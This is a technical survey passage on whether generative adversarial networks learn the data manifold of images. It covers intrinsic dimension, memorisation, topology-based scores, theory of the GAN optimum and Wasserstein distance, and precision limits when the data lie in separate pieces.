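The manifold hypothesis is not literally true of photographs. A camera sensor adds a small random error to each pixel, so two photographs of a motionless mug in constant light differ at almost every pixel. These errors move the image in all 196,608 directions, while a low-dimensional manifold extends in only a few of them.

Noise can move a photograph far from its noise-free version even when nobody can see the difference. If a photograph has 196,608 brightness values between 0 and 1, and the typical error in each is 0.01, the distance is about 0.01 × √196,608, or 4.4. Turning six or seven pixels from black to white would move the photograph about as far. A generator with 512 latent numbers cannot reproduce this noise. If its manifold is nearly flat at this scale, it can match the noise in only 512 of the 196,608 directions, which contain about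 0.3% of the noise's squared length.

"On the manifold" can therefore only mean "within some tolerance of it". The tolerance must be larger than the noise but smaller than the differences people care about, such as a missing earring or a different face. With no tolerance, the coverage claim fails for every GAN. A reconstruction error many times larger than the noise is more serious, because it means the generator has missed something in the scene.

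Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues accept that the exact version of the hypothesis may be "slightly off" and defend it as a first step towards understanding generative models. They say it can be relaxed by letting the dimension vary from place to place, allowing points where the set is not smooth, or requiring only that the data concentrate around a manifold. The last version fits noisy photographs best, and the argument about the number of examples still applies to it.

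Dimension depends on scale for the same reason. If points on a circle of radius 1 have random errors of about 0.01, they fill a thin ring. The ring is two-dimensional at scales far below 0.01 but looks like a curve at a scale of 0.1. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* deals with this by analysing a dataset at several scales. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with distance.

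In a collection of photographs, an image's nearest neighbour is usually a picture of something else, and the distance between the two is much larger than the noise. The dimension estimates of 13 to 43 therefore describe the coarse arrangement of whole collections. Nobody has enough photographs to measure whether the space between two neighbours contains a thin surface, a thick layer or something less regular.

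### Does a GAN's output have the same dimension?

Chaudhuri, Simmons and Abdelrazek (2024), in *Quantifying Manifolds*, tracked the dimension of a GAN's images during training. They took a small GAN with 100 latent numbers from an online tutorial and trained it on the cat photographs in CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data. They estimated dimension with TwoNN, which gave about 23 for the real photographs. The generated images started with a lower dimension and appeared to approach that value as training continued.

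We would expect this from a GAN that is learning the data manifold, but it is weak evidence. Chaudhuri and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it covers one small GAN and one kind of image. Their value of 23 is also about twice the 11 that Pope and colleagues got with TwoNN for all of CIFAR-10, although that dataset includes the cats. Schulte and Rügamer's results also mean that equal estimates can come from different true dimensions.

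#### Memorisation as a loss of dimension

A generator's dimension can also be too low in some places and right in others. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari et al., 2024) uses this to explain why generative models copy some training images. Its *manifold memorisation hypothesis* is that a model memorises an image when the model's manifold contains the image but has too low a local intrinsic dimension, which is the manifold's dimension at that image. If the dimension is zero, the model can only repeat the image exactly. If it is one or two, the model might change the colour of a car but always draw the same car in the same position.

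Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes of memorization. The first is overfitting, where the generator manifold has fewer dimensions at an image than the data manifold, so the model has missed real variation. The second is that the data manifold itself can have a low dimension at an image, for example because the training set contains many copies of it. A perfect model would then repeat the image too, so learning the data better would not help. Ross and colleagues suggest changing the data, for example by removing the duplicates, or steering the model towards images with a higher local dimension.

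Ross and colleagues tested the idea on StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small training sets, which had been trained on CIFAR-10. They generated 50,000 images, used two measures of similarity to find possible copies, and sorted these by eye into exact copies, partial copies and new images. For each image they estimated the generator's local dimension from the rank of its Jacobian. The full rank nearly always equalled the length of the latent code, because many directions changed the image by a tiny amount but hardly any by exactly zero. They therefore ignored the weakest 10% of all the directions they measured across the images. This fixes the average estimate at 90% of the code's length, so the result ranks the images more than it measures their dimension.

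The copies generally had lower local dimensions than the new images. For exact copies, the matching training images also had low dimensions, so the data were at least partly responsible. For partial copies, the matching training images had about the same dimension as other training images, which suggests that the GAN overfit. But the groups overlapped, and the lowest dimensions often belonged to plain images, such as an object on an empty background, that were not copies. Dividing each dimension by the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of complexity, separated the groups only slightly better.

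If the explanation is right, the coverage claim fails around the partial copies, because real images vary there in ways the generator's images cannot. But Ross and colleagues assume that the generator manifold roughly coincides with the data manifold, and note that otherwise the generator manifold's local dimension is irrelevant to memorisation.

### Components, holes and voids

Manifolds can also be compared by shape. Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of separate pieces (connected components), holes a loop could go around, and enclosed voids, like the inside of a football. A circle has one component, one hole and no voids.

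A dataset is a set of separate points, so it has no holes in this sense. *Persistent homology* addresses this by growing a ball around every point and recording which features appear and disappear. For example, 12 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 start as 12 components. When the balls reach a radius of 0.26, neighbouring balls touch, the components merge into one, and a hole appears in the middle. The hole closes when the radius reaches 1. It lasts for most of the process, so it probably belongs to the underlying shape. Holes that close almost as soon as they open are more likely to come from where the points happened to fall.

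*Geometry Score* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2018) turned this into a test for GANs. The program picks 64 random points from a dataset as landmarks and uses the other points to decide which landmarks to connect. As it relaxes the rule for connecting them, it records the fraction of the process during which there are no holes, one hole, two holes and so on. It repeats this 10,000 times with different landmarks and averages the results. The Geometry Score is the sum of the squared differences between the averages for real and generated images, so 0 means the averages are the same.

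On MNIST, the images from two GANs had hole counts very close to those of the real digits, and the newer GAN was closer for almost every digit. On CelebA faces, an ordinary DCGAN matched the real photographs very closely, with a score of 0.014. Khrulkov and Oseledets also trained a deliberately weak DCGAN with only 8 latent numbers and a much smaller network. Its images were nearly all alike, and the program most often found no holes in them. The weak model's score stayed high throughout training, while the ordinary model's fell quickly. The Inception Score, an older measure of image quality, did not show this difference.

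The test can therefore detect a collapsed generator, but a good score is less informative. Zhu and colleagues' participants mistook only 14.3% of DCGAN images for real photographs. Those images were not faces, but the result makes it doubtful that a DCGAN with a near-perfect hole count makes near-perfect images. Khrulkov and Oseledets do not claim that their score follows human judgement, and they recommend using it alongside FID. The score also counts only holes, ignoring components and voids.

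Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the components, holes and voids of the images from their cat GAN. The components approached those of the real images quickly, and the holes and voids more slowly. However, the researchers summarised each set of features in only two numbers, their total persistence and how evenly it was shared among them, so two datasets could agree on both numbers and still have holes in different places.

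#### The same shape in a different place

Matching dimension and topology would not establish any of the four claims, even if we could measure both perfectly. Khrulkov and Oseledets point out that their score stays the same if the whole dataset shifts by a constant. For example, brightening every generated image by the same large amount would move the generator manifold far from the data without changing its dimension or its holes.

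Generator B in the circle example shows the same thing. Its circle of radius 1.1 and the data's circle of radius 1 both have dimension one, one component and one hole, but B's outputs are all in the wrong place. Generator C also matches the data on all three, because its uneven frequencies do not change the shape. Only generator A does not match, because half a circle has no hole. A clear mismatch in topology is therefore good evidence that a generator has missed part of the data or added something to it, but a match does not show where its images lie.

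## Can a GAN learn a manifold in principle?

A GAN can learn a manifold in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the adversarial game has a single optimum, at which the generator's distribution equals the data distribution, as the strict density claim requires. But the proof relies on conditions that no real GAN meets, and much of the later theory is about how much of the result holds without them.

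### The optimum of the game

The proof starts by finding the best discriminator for a fixed generator. Let p(x) be the density of real images at x and q(x) the density of generated ones. V is then the integral over all images of

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

D can take any value at each image, so we can maximise this expression separately at every x. Setting its derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

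Where real images are three times as dense as generated ones, for example, the best discriminator outputs 0.75. Putting D* back into V leaves a quantity that depends only on the generator:

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖m) is the average of log(p(x)/m(x)) over images x drawn from p. The JSD is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, and it reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. The lowest value the generator can achieve is therefore −log 4, which occurs when q equals p and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

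Suppose half of all real faces have glasses, 90% of generated faces do, and nothing else differs. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 for a face with glasses and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for one without. V is then −1.18, compared with −1.39 when the two distributions match, and the JSD is 0.10. The generator can lower V by drawing fewer glasses.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the optimum if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its own optimum before every generator update, and each update improves the distribution q directly. In practice, training changes q only through the generator's weights, and they note that this creates many points where training could settle. They also gave the discriminator only one update per generator update, because training it fully each time would be too slow and would cause overfitting.

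The theorem also assumes unlimited data. If we treat a finite training set as the whole data distribution, the optimum is a generator that outputs only the training images, each equally often. A GAN that reached this optimum would therefore fail to learn the manifold, like the generator that memorised 100 points on the circle.

### Thin sets and perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou found a problem that would remain even with unlimited data. If the data manifold and the generator manifold are both thin and do not touch, some smooth discriminator outputs exactly 1 around every real image and exactly 0 around every generated one. A small change to a generated image then does not change its score, which gives the generator no gradient to improve with.

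The same happens if the two sets merely cross. Two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points, which have zero probability, so a discriminator can still classify everything else correctly. It fails only if the curves overlap along a stretch, and Arjovsky and Bottou prove that an arbitrarily small random shift almost surely removes any such overlap. In a space of 196,608 dimensions, thin sets in random positions would not cross at all, just as two wires in a room usually pass without touching. The JSD is then log 2, however close the sets are.

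They tested this on a DCGAN after 1, 10 and 25 passes through its training data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Even after 25 passes, when the images looked very good, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in the best case. This fits the theory, although the discriminator may have relied on a small artefact in the images rather than a fault people would notice.

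The theorem of 2014 therefore needs an optimal discriminator, but an optimal discriminator gives the generator nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy, which is to train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Arjovsky and Bottou show that with an optimal discriminator, this changes the generator in the direction that lowers

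KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

KL(q‖p) is very large if the generator makes images unlike the real ones, but small if it only leaves some real images out. This would explain why GANs make realistic images but miss much of the variety, which brings the sample claim closer to holding than the coverage claim. However, the formula requires the two distributions to have overlapping densities, which distributions on thin sets lack. "Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" found that with thin sets and a nearly perfect discriminator, the alternative loss gave large, noisy gradients that made the images worse.

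### Measuring how far apart the sets are

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two parallel lines. The real data are points (0, z), with z uniform between 0 and 1, and the generator outputs points (t, z). The generator can adjust only t, the distance between the lines.

If t is not 0, only one of the distributions has density at any point on either line, so the average m is half that density. The logarithm in both KL terms is then log 2 everywhere, so the JSD is log 2. The JSD is the same for t = 1 and t = 0.001, and drops to 0 only when the lines coincide. Its slope is therefore zero whenever t is not 0, and a generator that follows the slope would never move.

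The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving every point sideways by t turns one line into the other, and no other way of moving the points has a smaller average distance, because the lines' average horizontal positions differ by t. The Wasserstein distance is therefore t, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

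A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic f, which can output any number but whose slope may not exceed 1. The largest possible value of

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

is the Wasserstein distance. For the two lines, a critic that falls by 1 for every unit moved to the right achieves this maximum. The limit on the slope prevents the critic from jumping between two flat levels across a narrow gap, so the generator still gets a useful direction. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit only roughly, by keeping every weight of the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it.

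The Wasserstein distance also bounds the average error in two of the four claims, the coverage claim and the sample claim. Any plan for moving the probability pairs real images with generated ones. The average distance from a real image to the generator manifold therefore cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance, and neither can the average distance from a generated image to the data manifold. If the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, both claims hold to within 0.1 on average.

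### Which loss makes the manifolds overlap?

Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the JSD has an advantage here. They assume that the two manifolds have the same dimension and that each distribution has a density on its own manifold. They prove that any JSD below log 2 then guarantees an overlap with positive area (or length or volume, depending on the dimension). A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee any overlap, because shifting all of a generator's outputs by a tiny random amount hardly changes the distance but removes the overlap. This works for any generator, so a larger network does not help.

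According to their abstract, optimising the JSD forces the manifolds to "perfectly match". The theorem shows less, since a JSD between 0 and log 2 guarantees only some overlap. A JSD of exactly 0 means the distributions are equal, but so does a Wasserstein distance of 0.

The three faulty generators from the circle example show how differently the two measures treat the same errors:

| | A: half the circle | B: radius 1.1 | C: uneven circle |
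|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Wasserstein distance | at least 0.64 | 0.10 | at least 0.78 |

(The lower bounds for A and C are the distances between the average real point and the average generated point.)

B has the worst possible JSD, although each of its outputs is only 0.1 from the data, and by far the best Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein ranking is more useful for photographs, because sensor noise already rules out an exact match. Lui and colleagues also acknowledge that the image quality of GANs trained with the JSD does not match their theory. They suggest that this may be because real networks and datasets are finite, and because training optimises only a lower bound on the JSD.

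### Can a network produce any manifold?

Whatever its loss, a GAN can learn the data manifold only if some generator can produce it. *Universality Theorems for Generative Models* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2019) proves that generators can approximate any connected manifold that is finite in extent and includes its limit points. If the manifold has d dimensions, then for any tolerance ε > 0, some network with d latent numbers produces a set within Hausdorff distance ε of it. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Measured from the data circle, it is 1.41 for generator A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C.

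A sphere of radius 1 illustrates the proof. Each two-number code gives the direction and length of a walk from the north pole. Walks of length up to π reach every point, so this rule maps a flat disc of radius π onto the whole sphere. Similar walks along shortest paths cover any manifold the theorem allows. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous rule to within ε, so every output is within ε of the manifold, and every point on the manifold is within ε of an output.

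The sample and coverage claims can therefore both hold to within any tolerance. The theorem does not bound the size of the network or guarantee that training would find it. It also does not guarantee that the outputs match the density of the data. If we draw codes uniformly from the disc, far too many outputs land near the south pole, because the whole rim maps to it. If the data lie in separate pieces, the construction has to connect them with thin tunnels of outputs.

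### How many examples does it take?

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, take both networks and finite data into account. They prove that the expected error of a suitably designed GAN is at most

C (log n)^c × max(n^(−(β+γ)/(2β+d)), n^(−1/2))

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. β is the smoothness of the data's density, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. γ is the smoothness of the functions used to compare the two distributions, and γ = 1 corresponds to the Wasserstein distance. C and c do not depend on n. The number of pixels affects the constants but not the exponent.

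If d = 26, the lower of the two ImageNet estimates by Pope and colleagues, and β = γ = 1, the exponent is −2/28, or −1/14. With a million examples, the factor is 0.37, and halving it takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many. If the density were smoother, with β = 12, halving the factor would take only about 14 times as many. For data with no low-dimensional structure, d would be 196,608, and halving the factor with β = 1 would take about 2⁹⁸³⁰⁵ times as many. The formula cannot predict the error of an actual GAN because the constants are unknown, but it shows how much a GAN could gain from the data lying on a manifold.

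The rate is optimal apart from the logarithm, meaning that no method can guarantee a better one for all distributions of this type. Earlier work proved only slower rates for GANs. Under one earlier bound, halving the error in the case above would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many examples.

These guarantees apply to an idealised GAN. The data manifold must have the shape of a torus (a closed loop in one dimension, the surface of a doughnut in two). It must not cross itself or come too close to doing so, and the density on it must not fall too near zero. The latent code must have exactly d numbers. Stéphanovitch and colleagues also choose special families of networks, with sizes that depend on n and the smoothness, and assume that training solves the game exactly.

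*Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) extends the same rate from tori to smooth manifolds of any shape, provided they have no edges. The new method covers the manifold with several patches, much as an atlas covers the Earth with several maps. To generate an example, it picks a patch at random and feeds random numbers to that patch's own function. The method still trains against a critic, but its generator is not a single continuous network, as it is in an ordinary GAN.

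### What a limited discriminator misses

Real discriminators have a fixed number of weights, which limits what they can detect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that outputs only a finite list of images, drawn at random from the real distribution. They prove that if the list has roughly p log p/ε² images, then almost certainly no discriminator with p weights can distinguish the generator from the full data distribution by more than ε.

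A discriminator with p weights has only a limited number of noticeably different versions. A large enough random sample of images therefore gives nearly the same average output as the full distribution for all of them at once. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help it tell the two apart, because it is limited by its size.

With a million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, before constants and logarithms. A generator with that many different images would look varied to anyone. Its output would still be a set of separate points, so it could cover the manifold only to within a tolerance set by the gaps between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the general lesson that a small distance measured by a restricted discriminator can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart.

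An unlimited discriminator has the opposite fault, because it can distinguish a distribution from a random sample of it. Arora and colleagues show this with a high-dimensional Gaussian. Unless the sample is enormous, the JSD between the sample and the Gaussian is log 2 and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1, although a typical point is only about 1 from the centre. A generator with exactly the right distribution would therefore score badly against a finite training set, while one that memorised the training set would score almost perfectly. A limited discriminator avoids this because it gives a sample of about p log p/ε² examples nearly the same score as the full distribution.

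Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, describe this as a dilemma and propose a solution. The discriminators only need to be good at detecting the faults of one particular family of generators. They show that GANs with such discriminators can in principle learn a distribution in Wasserstein distance from a reasonable number of examples. The optimal rates of Stéphanovitch and colleagues depend on a similar choice of discriminators, which are too weak to reliably tell separate points from a smooth distribution. This removes the reward for memorising.

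### The birthday test

Arora and colleagues proved that a generator with few images could fool the discriminator, not that training produces one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for such generators with a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. More generally, if a generator has N equally likely images, a sample of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. (They presented the test again in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, with Andrej Risteski.)

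One test estimated how many distinct images a generator could produce by looking for near-duplicates in its samples, since a continuous generator is not expected to produce exact duplicates. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, and a person decided whether any pair showed essentially the same image. If samples of size s contained a duplicate at least half the time, the estimate was about s² distinct images.

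For a DCGAN trained on the CelebA faces, 400 images were enough, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had more than 200,000 photographs. A design called ALI, which also learns to map images back to codes, needed 1,000 images, suggesting about a million faces. On CIFAR-10, they tested a GAN that takes a category label:

| Category | Sample size with a duplicate at least half the time | Estimated distinct images |
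|---|---|---|
| Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so these GANs had not simply memorised their data. Diversity grew roughly in proportion to the size of the DCGAN's discriminator before levelling off, as the theory suggests. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test, however.

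The estimates depend on the assumption that all images are equally likely. If one image had a probability of 10% and the rest never repeated, a sample of 20 would probably contain a duplicate. A low estimate is therefore strong evidence against the density claim but weaker evidence against coverage. The estimates also depend on what a person counts as a duplicate. CelebA's photographs show only about 11,000 people, so a random 400 of them would contain about seven pairs of the same person, though usually with a different pose or background. The test covered GANs from 2017 or earlier, so it does not show that StyleGAN-XL or R3GAN has the same problem.

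### Latent codes that are too short or too long

If the latent code has fewer dimensions than the data manifold, the generator manifold can't match it exactly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the data and generator distributions is then log 2 for any such generator, provided the data have a density on their manifold. But the two manifolds can still be close. *Deep Generative Models* (2025) proves that any finite-sized manifold can be approximated to within any tolerance by a manifold of lower dimension. The proof constructs a smooth lower-dimensional surface that passes through a finite set of points on the original manifold.

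Such a surface has to be extremely folded. A thread that passes within 0.01 of every point in a square of side 1 must be about 50 units long, and in a cube of side 1 it must be about 3,200. A generator with a single latent number would have to trace that whole length as the number goes from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in the number would move the output a long way. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a generator, and one with few latent numbers is more likely to leave out some of the variation in the data.

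A code that is too long causes a milder problem. Khrulkov and Oseledets show that a generator keeps every dimension of the code, for almost any choice of weights, if no layer has fewer outputs than inputs and the activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing. A 512-number code then produces a 512-dimensional set, which cannot lie inside a manifold of dimension 26. But the set can be so thin in the extra directions that they hardly matter. For the circle, a generator with two latent numbers might fill a ring 0.02 wide, with every output within 0.01 of the data. This would fit what Ross and colleagues saw in StyleGAN2-ADA, where the Jacobian nearly always had full rank but moving the code in many directions barely changed the image.

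Nobody knows whether StyleGAN-XL's 64 numbers are too few or too many. They exceed both of Pope and colleagues' estimates for ImageNet, 26 and 43, but those estimates may be far too low.

### Do practical GANs meet the conditions?

Practical GANs clearly fail some of the conditions, and nobody can tell whether they meet others. A GAN that fails a theorem's condition may still learn the manifold, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

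| Condition | Needed by | Do practical GANs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal discriminator before every generator update | Goodfellow and colleagues | No. The original GAN used one discriminator update per generator update, and the Wasserstein GAN five. |
| A large enough generator | Khrulkov and Oseledets | Unknown, because the theorem gives no size. |
| Data on one smooth manifold without edges, with a density that stays away from zero | Stéphanovitch | Doubtful. Brown and colleagues found signs of separate pieces, and some kinds of image are very rare. |
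| A latent code as long as the intrinsic dimension | Stéphanovitch and colleagues | Unknown, because nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of photographs. |
| Discriminators suited to the family of generators | Bai and colleagues | Unknown for the large networks that make photographs. |
| An exact solution to the training game | Stéphanovitch and colleagues | Not guaranteed. Even where a solution exists, Arora and colleagues note that ordinary training may not find it. |

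## How well do GANs do when the true manifold is known?

On simple artificial images, at least two kinds of GAN did well both at making valid images and at covering the full range of them. GANs do worse when the data manifold consists of separate pieces, for a reason that also applies to photographs.

The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so for a direct test, researchers build one themselves, for example from drawings of a single simple shape, and train a GAN on it. They can then compute the distance from any image to the nearest valid drawing.

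### Triangles

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, trained GANs on grey-scale images of triangles. Two coordinates for each of its three corners specify a triangle, so if nothing else varies, the images lie on a six-dimensional manifold. This manifold is in one piece, since moving the corners smoothly can turn any triangle into any other.

To measure precision, they generated 1,024 images and searched for the valid triangle closest to each one. The search moved a triangle's corners step by step to reduce the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixels. Such a search can get stuck, so they ran it from five random starting triangles. Precision was the share of images with a squared distance below 0.75. This tolerance is strict if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because switching one pixel from black to white then adds 1 to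 the squared distance.

To measure recall, they took 1,024 triangles from a test set and used inversion to search for the latent code whose output was closest to each triangle. Recall was the share of triangles that the generator reproduced to within the same squared distance of 0.75. These scores test the sample and coverage claims much more directly than scores based on a classifier's features. But both searches can miss the closest match, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

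Lucic and colleagues combined the two scores into one, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For example, a generator with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45.

They tested several kinds of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of autoencoder with random codes. Each model had a latent code of 64 numbers, and they tried 100 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for each one. Even so, many of the models had trouble reaching a high F1. The Wasserstein GAN and the non-saturating GAN, which trains its generator to maximise log D(G(z)), had high precision and recall. The VAE and BEGAN, a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, did poorly.

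Some models failed by making good triangles with little variety. Others had fairly good coverage of the triangles but poor sample quality, because they also made shapes that were not convex.

The two successes are good evidence that a GAN can come close to satisfying both claims when the manifold is simple and connected. They succeeded even though their latent codes were far longer than the six numbers needed. But the models date from 2017 and were judged by the best of up to 100 attempts, and the test did not measure whether they made each kind of triangle equally often. Success on triangles is also weak evidence of success on photographs. In the same study, BEGAN had a better FID on CelebA faces (38.9) than the Wasserstein GAN (41.3) or the non-saturating GAN (55.0), although both beat it on triangles.

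### Data in separate pieces

Many kinds of data may not form one connected manifold. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether one could gradually turn a picture of a bird into a picture of a cat without passing through images that are neither. If not, birds and cats lie on separate pieces. An ordinary GAN is a continuous function of a connected set of latent codes, so its outputs are connected too. If it generates both birds and cats, it must also generate images that are neither.

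The simplest example has real data at only two points, −2 and +2, each with probability one half. The latent code z is a single number, uniform between −1 and 1. A perfect generator would output −2 for every negative z and +2 for every positive z, which requires a jump at z = 0. A continuous generator that reaches both points must also output every value between them.

How often this happens depends on how steep the generator is. If its slope is at most L, it needs a stretch of codes at least 4/L long to rise from −2 to +2. The whole range of codes has length 2, so at least 2/L of the probability falls strictly between the points. This minimum is 10% for L = 20 and 1% for L = 200, and it stays above zero for any finite L.

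These in-between outputs violate the sample claim but not the coverage claim, since both real points still have codes. The generator could avoid them by always outputting +2, but would then miss half the data. Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that this trade-off is one reason GANs leave out parts of their training data. They also point out that a single continuous generator cannot memorise a training set exactly, for the same reason.

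GAN designers often limit how steep the generator can be. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) note in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that BigGAN and StyleGAN2 both do this to make training more stable. The limit makes it harder for the generator to cross the gaps between modes quickly.

### Using several generators

Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on points from four separate line segments. In all five runs, it learned one connected shape that covered the segments and the space between some of them. The shape avoided the centre, which kept the part of it outside the real data small.

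Their remedy is to use several generators, so that each can cover a different piece. Another network predicts which generator produced each output, and the generators are rewarded when the prediction is correct. This discourages them from overlapping. But with ten generators for four segments, each supplying a tenth of the output, several have to share a segment without overlapping, and they leave parts of it uncovered. The program therefore also learns how often to use each generator, and can stop using unnecessary ones. With this change, the model learned the four segments correctly.

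They also combined 20,000 photographs of faces with 20,000 of bedrooms to make a set of real images with an obvious gap in it. A single generator made some images that were part face and part bedroom. Five generators with fixed, equal probabilities avoided these mixtures, but the unneeded generators made images that resembled neither. Five generators with learned probabilities made only faces and bedrooms in the samples shown. The FID scores were nevertheless close, at 8.30 for the single generator, 7.96 with fixed probabilities and 7.67 with learned ones.

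The face and bedroom experiment shows that the problem occurs with real photographs when the gap is large enough. Khayatkhoei and colleagues say they assumed that ordinary image collections contain such gaps, and the experiment does not show that they do.

### A limit on precision

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, extended the two-point example to latent codes of any length. They assume that the codes come from a standard Gaussian and that the generator's slope is at most L in every direction. The data lie on two manifolds a distance D apart, with half the probability on each, and the generator produces both equally often. Its precision α must then satisfy

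α + D/(√(2π) L) × exp(−½ Φ⁻¹(α/2)²) ≤ 1

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When D/L is small, this means that precision is at most about 1 − 0.4 D/L. For a gap of 4 and a slope of 20, as in the example above, the limit is 92%.

The proof puts a lower bound on the probability that the generator produces an image on neither manifold. A code that produces an image on one manifold must be at least D/L away from any code that produces an image on the other, because a shorter step in latent space changes the image by less than D, the gap between the manifolds. The codes in between produce images on neither. A theorem about Gaussians implies that these codes have the least total probability when they form a flat strip through the centre of the latent space. This is true in any number of dimensions, so a longer latent code does not raise the limit.

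More pieces make the problem worse. Tanielian and colleagues add an assumption about how the pieces divide up the latent space, and show that the limit for a large number M of equally likely pieces, all covered, is about

exp(−ε²/2 − ε√(2 ln M)), with ε = D/(2L)

If D/L is still 0.2, precision is at most about 69% for 1,000 pieces and 59% for a million. This limit tends to zero very slowly as the number of pieces grows. Widening the gaps between pieces lowers precision much more. In a two-dimensional test with 25 pieces spaced 27 units apart, precision was close to zero.

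The formula gives no figure for photographs, because the size of the gaps between their manifolds is unknown. It also does not apply to a generator that leaves out most of the pieces, which can have perfect precision.

### Rejecting the steepest outputs

The theory suggests a way to find bad images. A generator that crosses gaps quickly is steepest there, so its Jacobian should be largest at the codes that produce images between the pieces. Tanielian and colleagues estimate the size of the Jacobian by changing each code slightly in ten random directions and measuring how much the image changes. They then discard the images with the largest values, which requires no retraining.

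It worked very well on points from nine separate clusters, where keeping the 70% of outputs with the smallest Jacobians gave almost perfect precision. The gains on images were smaller. These tests used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and measured precision and recall in a classifier's feature space:

| Images kept | MNIST, precision | MNIST, recall | Fashion-MNIST, precision | Fashion-MNIST, recall |
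|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 84.9% |

The discarded images included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6, and shoes with impossible shapes, as the theory predicts. But the figures imply that about 83% of the discarded MNIST images counted as good, and on both collections the discarded fifth contained only about 40% of the bad images. Steepness therefore helps identify bad images, but most of them came from codes where the generator was less steep. Either the method misses many of the gaps, or these GANs also made bad images for other reasons.

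Khayatkhoei and colleagues' method did about as well on MNIST, with a precision of 93.4%, and less well on Fashion-MNIST, with 87.4%. It also improved FID on both datasets, but discarding a fifth of the images made FID much worse.

### Are gaps a bigger problem than dimension?

A GAN's manifold can differ from the data manifold because the data are in separate pieces or because the GAN's manifold has the wrong dimension. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two causes in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*. They first trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 with category labels and a latent code of only five numbers, so its images of each category formed a set of at most five dimensions. They then trained new GANs on these images without labels, varying the length of the latent code.

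Precision fell sharply when the code was too short. Once the code was long enough, precision levelled off at the same value for the artificial images as for the real CIFAR-10 photographs. If high dimension were the main obstacle, the artificial images should have been easier to learn. Issenhuth and colleagues conclude that the gaps between categories matter more. The experiment is good evidence against dimension as the main cause, but weaker evidence for gaps, since both sets of images could be hard to learn for some other reason.

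They also tried to check directly that CIFAR-10 has gaps. They converted the photographs to features, grouped them into clusters with k-means, and found that a simple classifier with flat boundaries could separate the clusters with 93.9% accuracy. This is weak evidence, because k-means always divides data along flat boundaries, so clusters cut from a single continuous cloud would be just as easy to separate.

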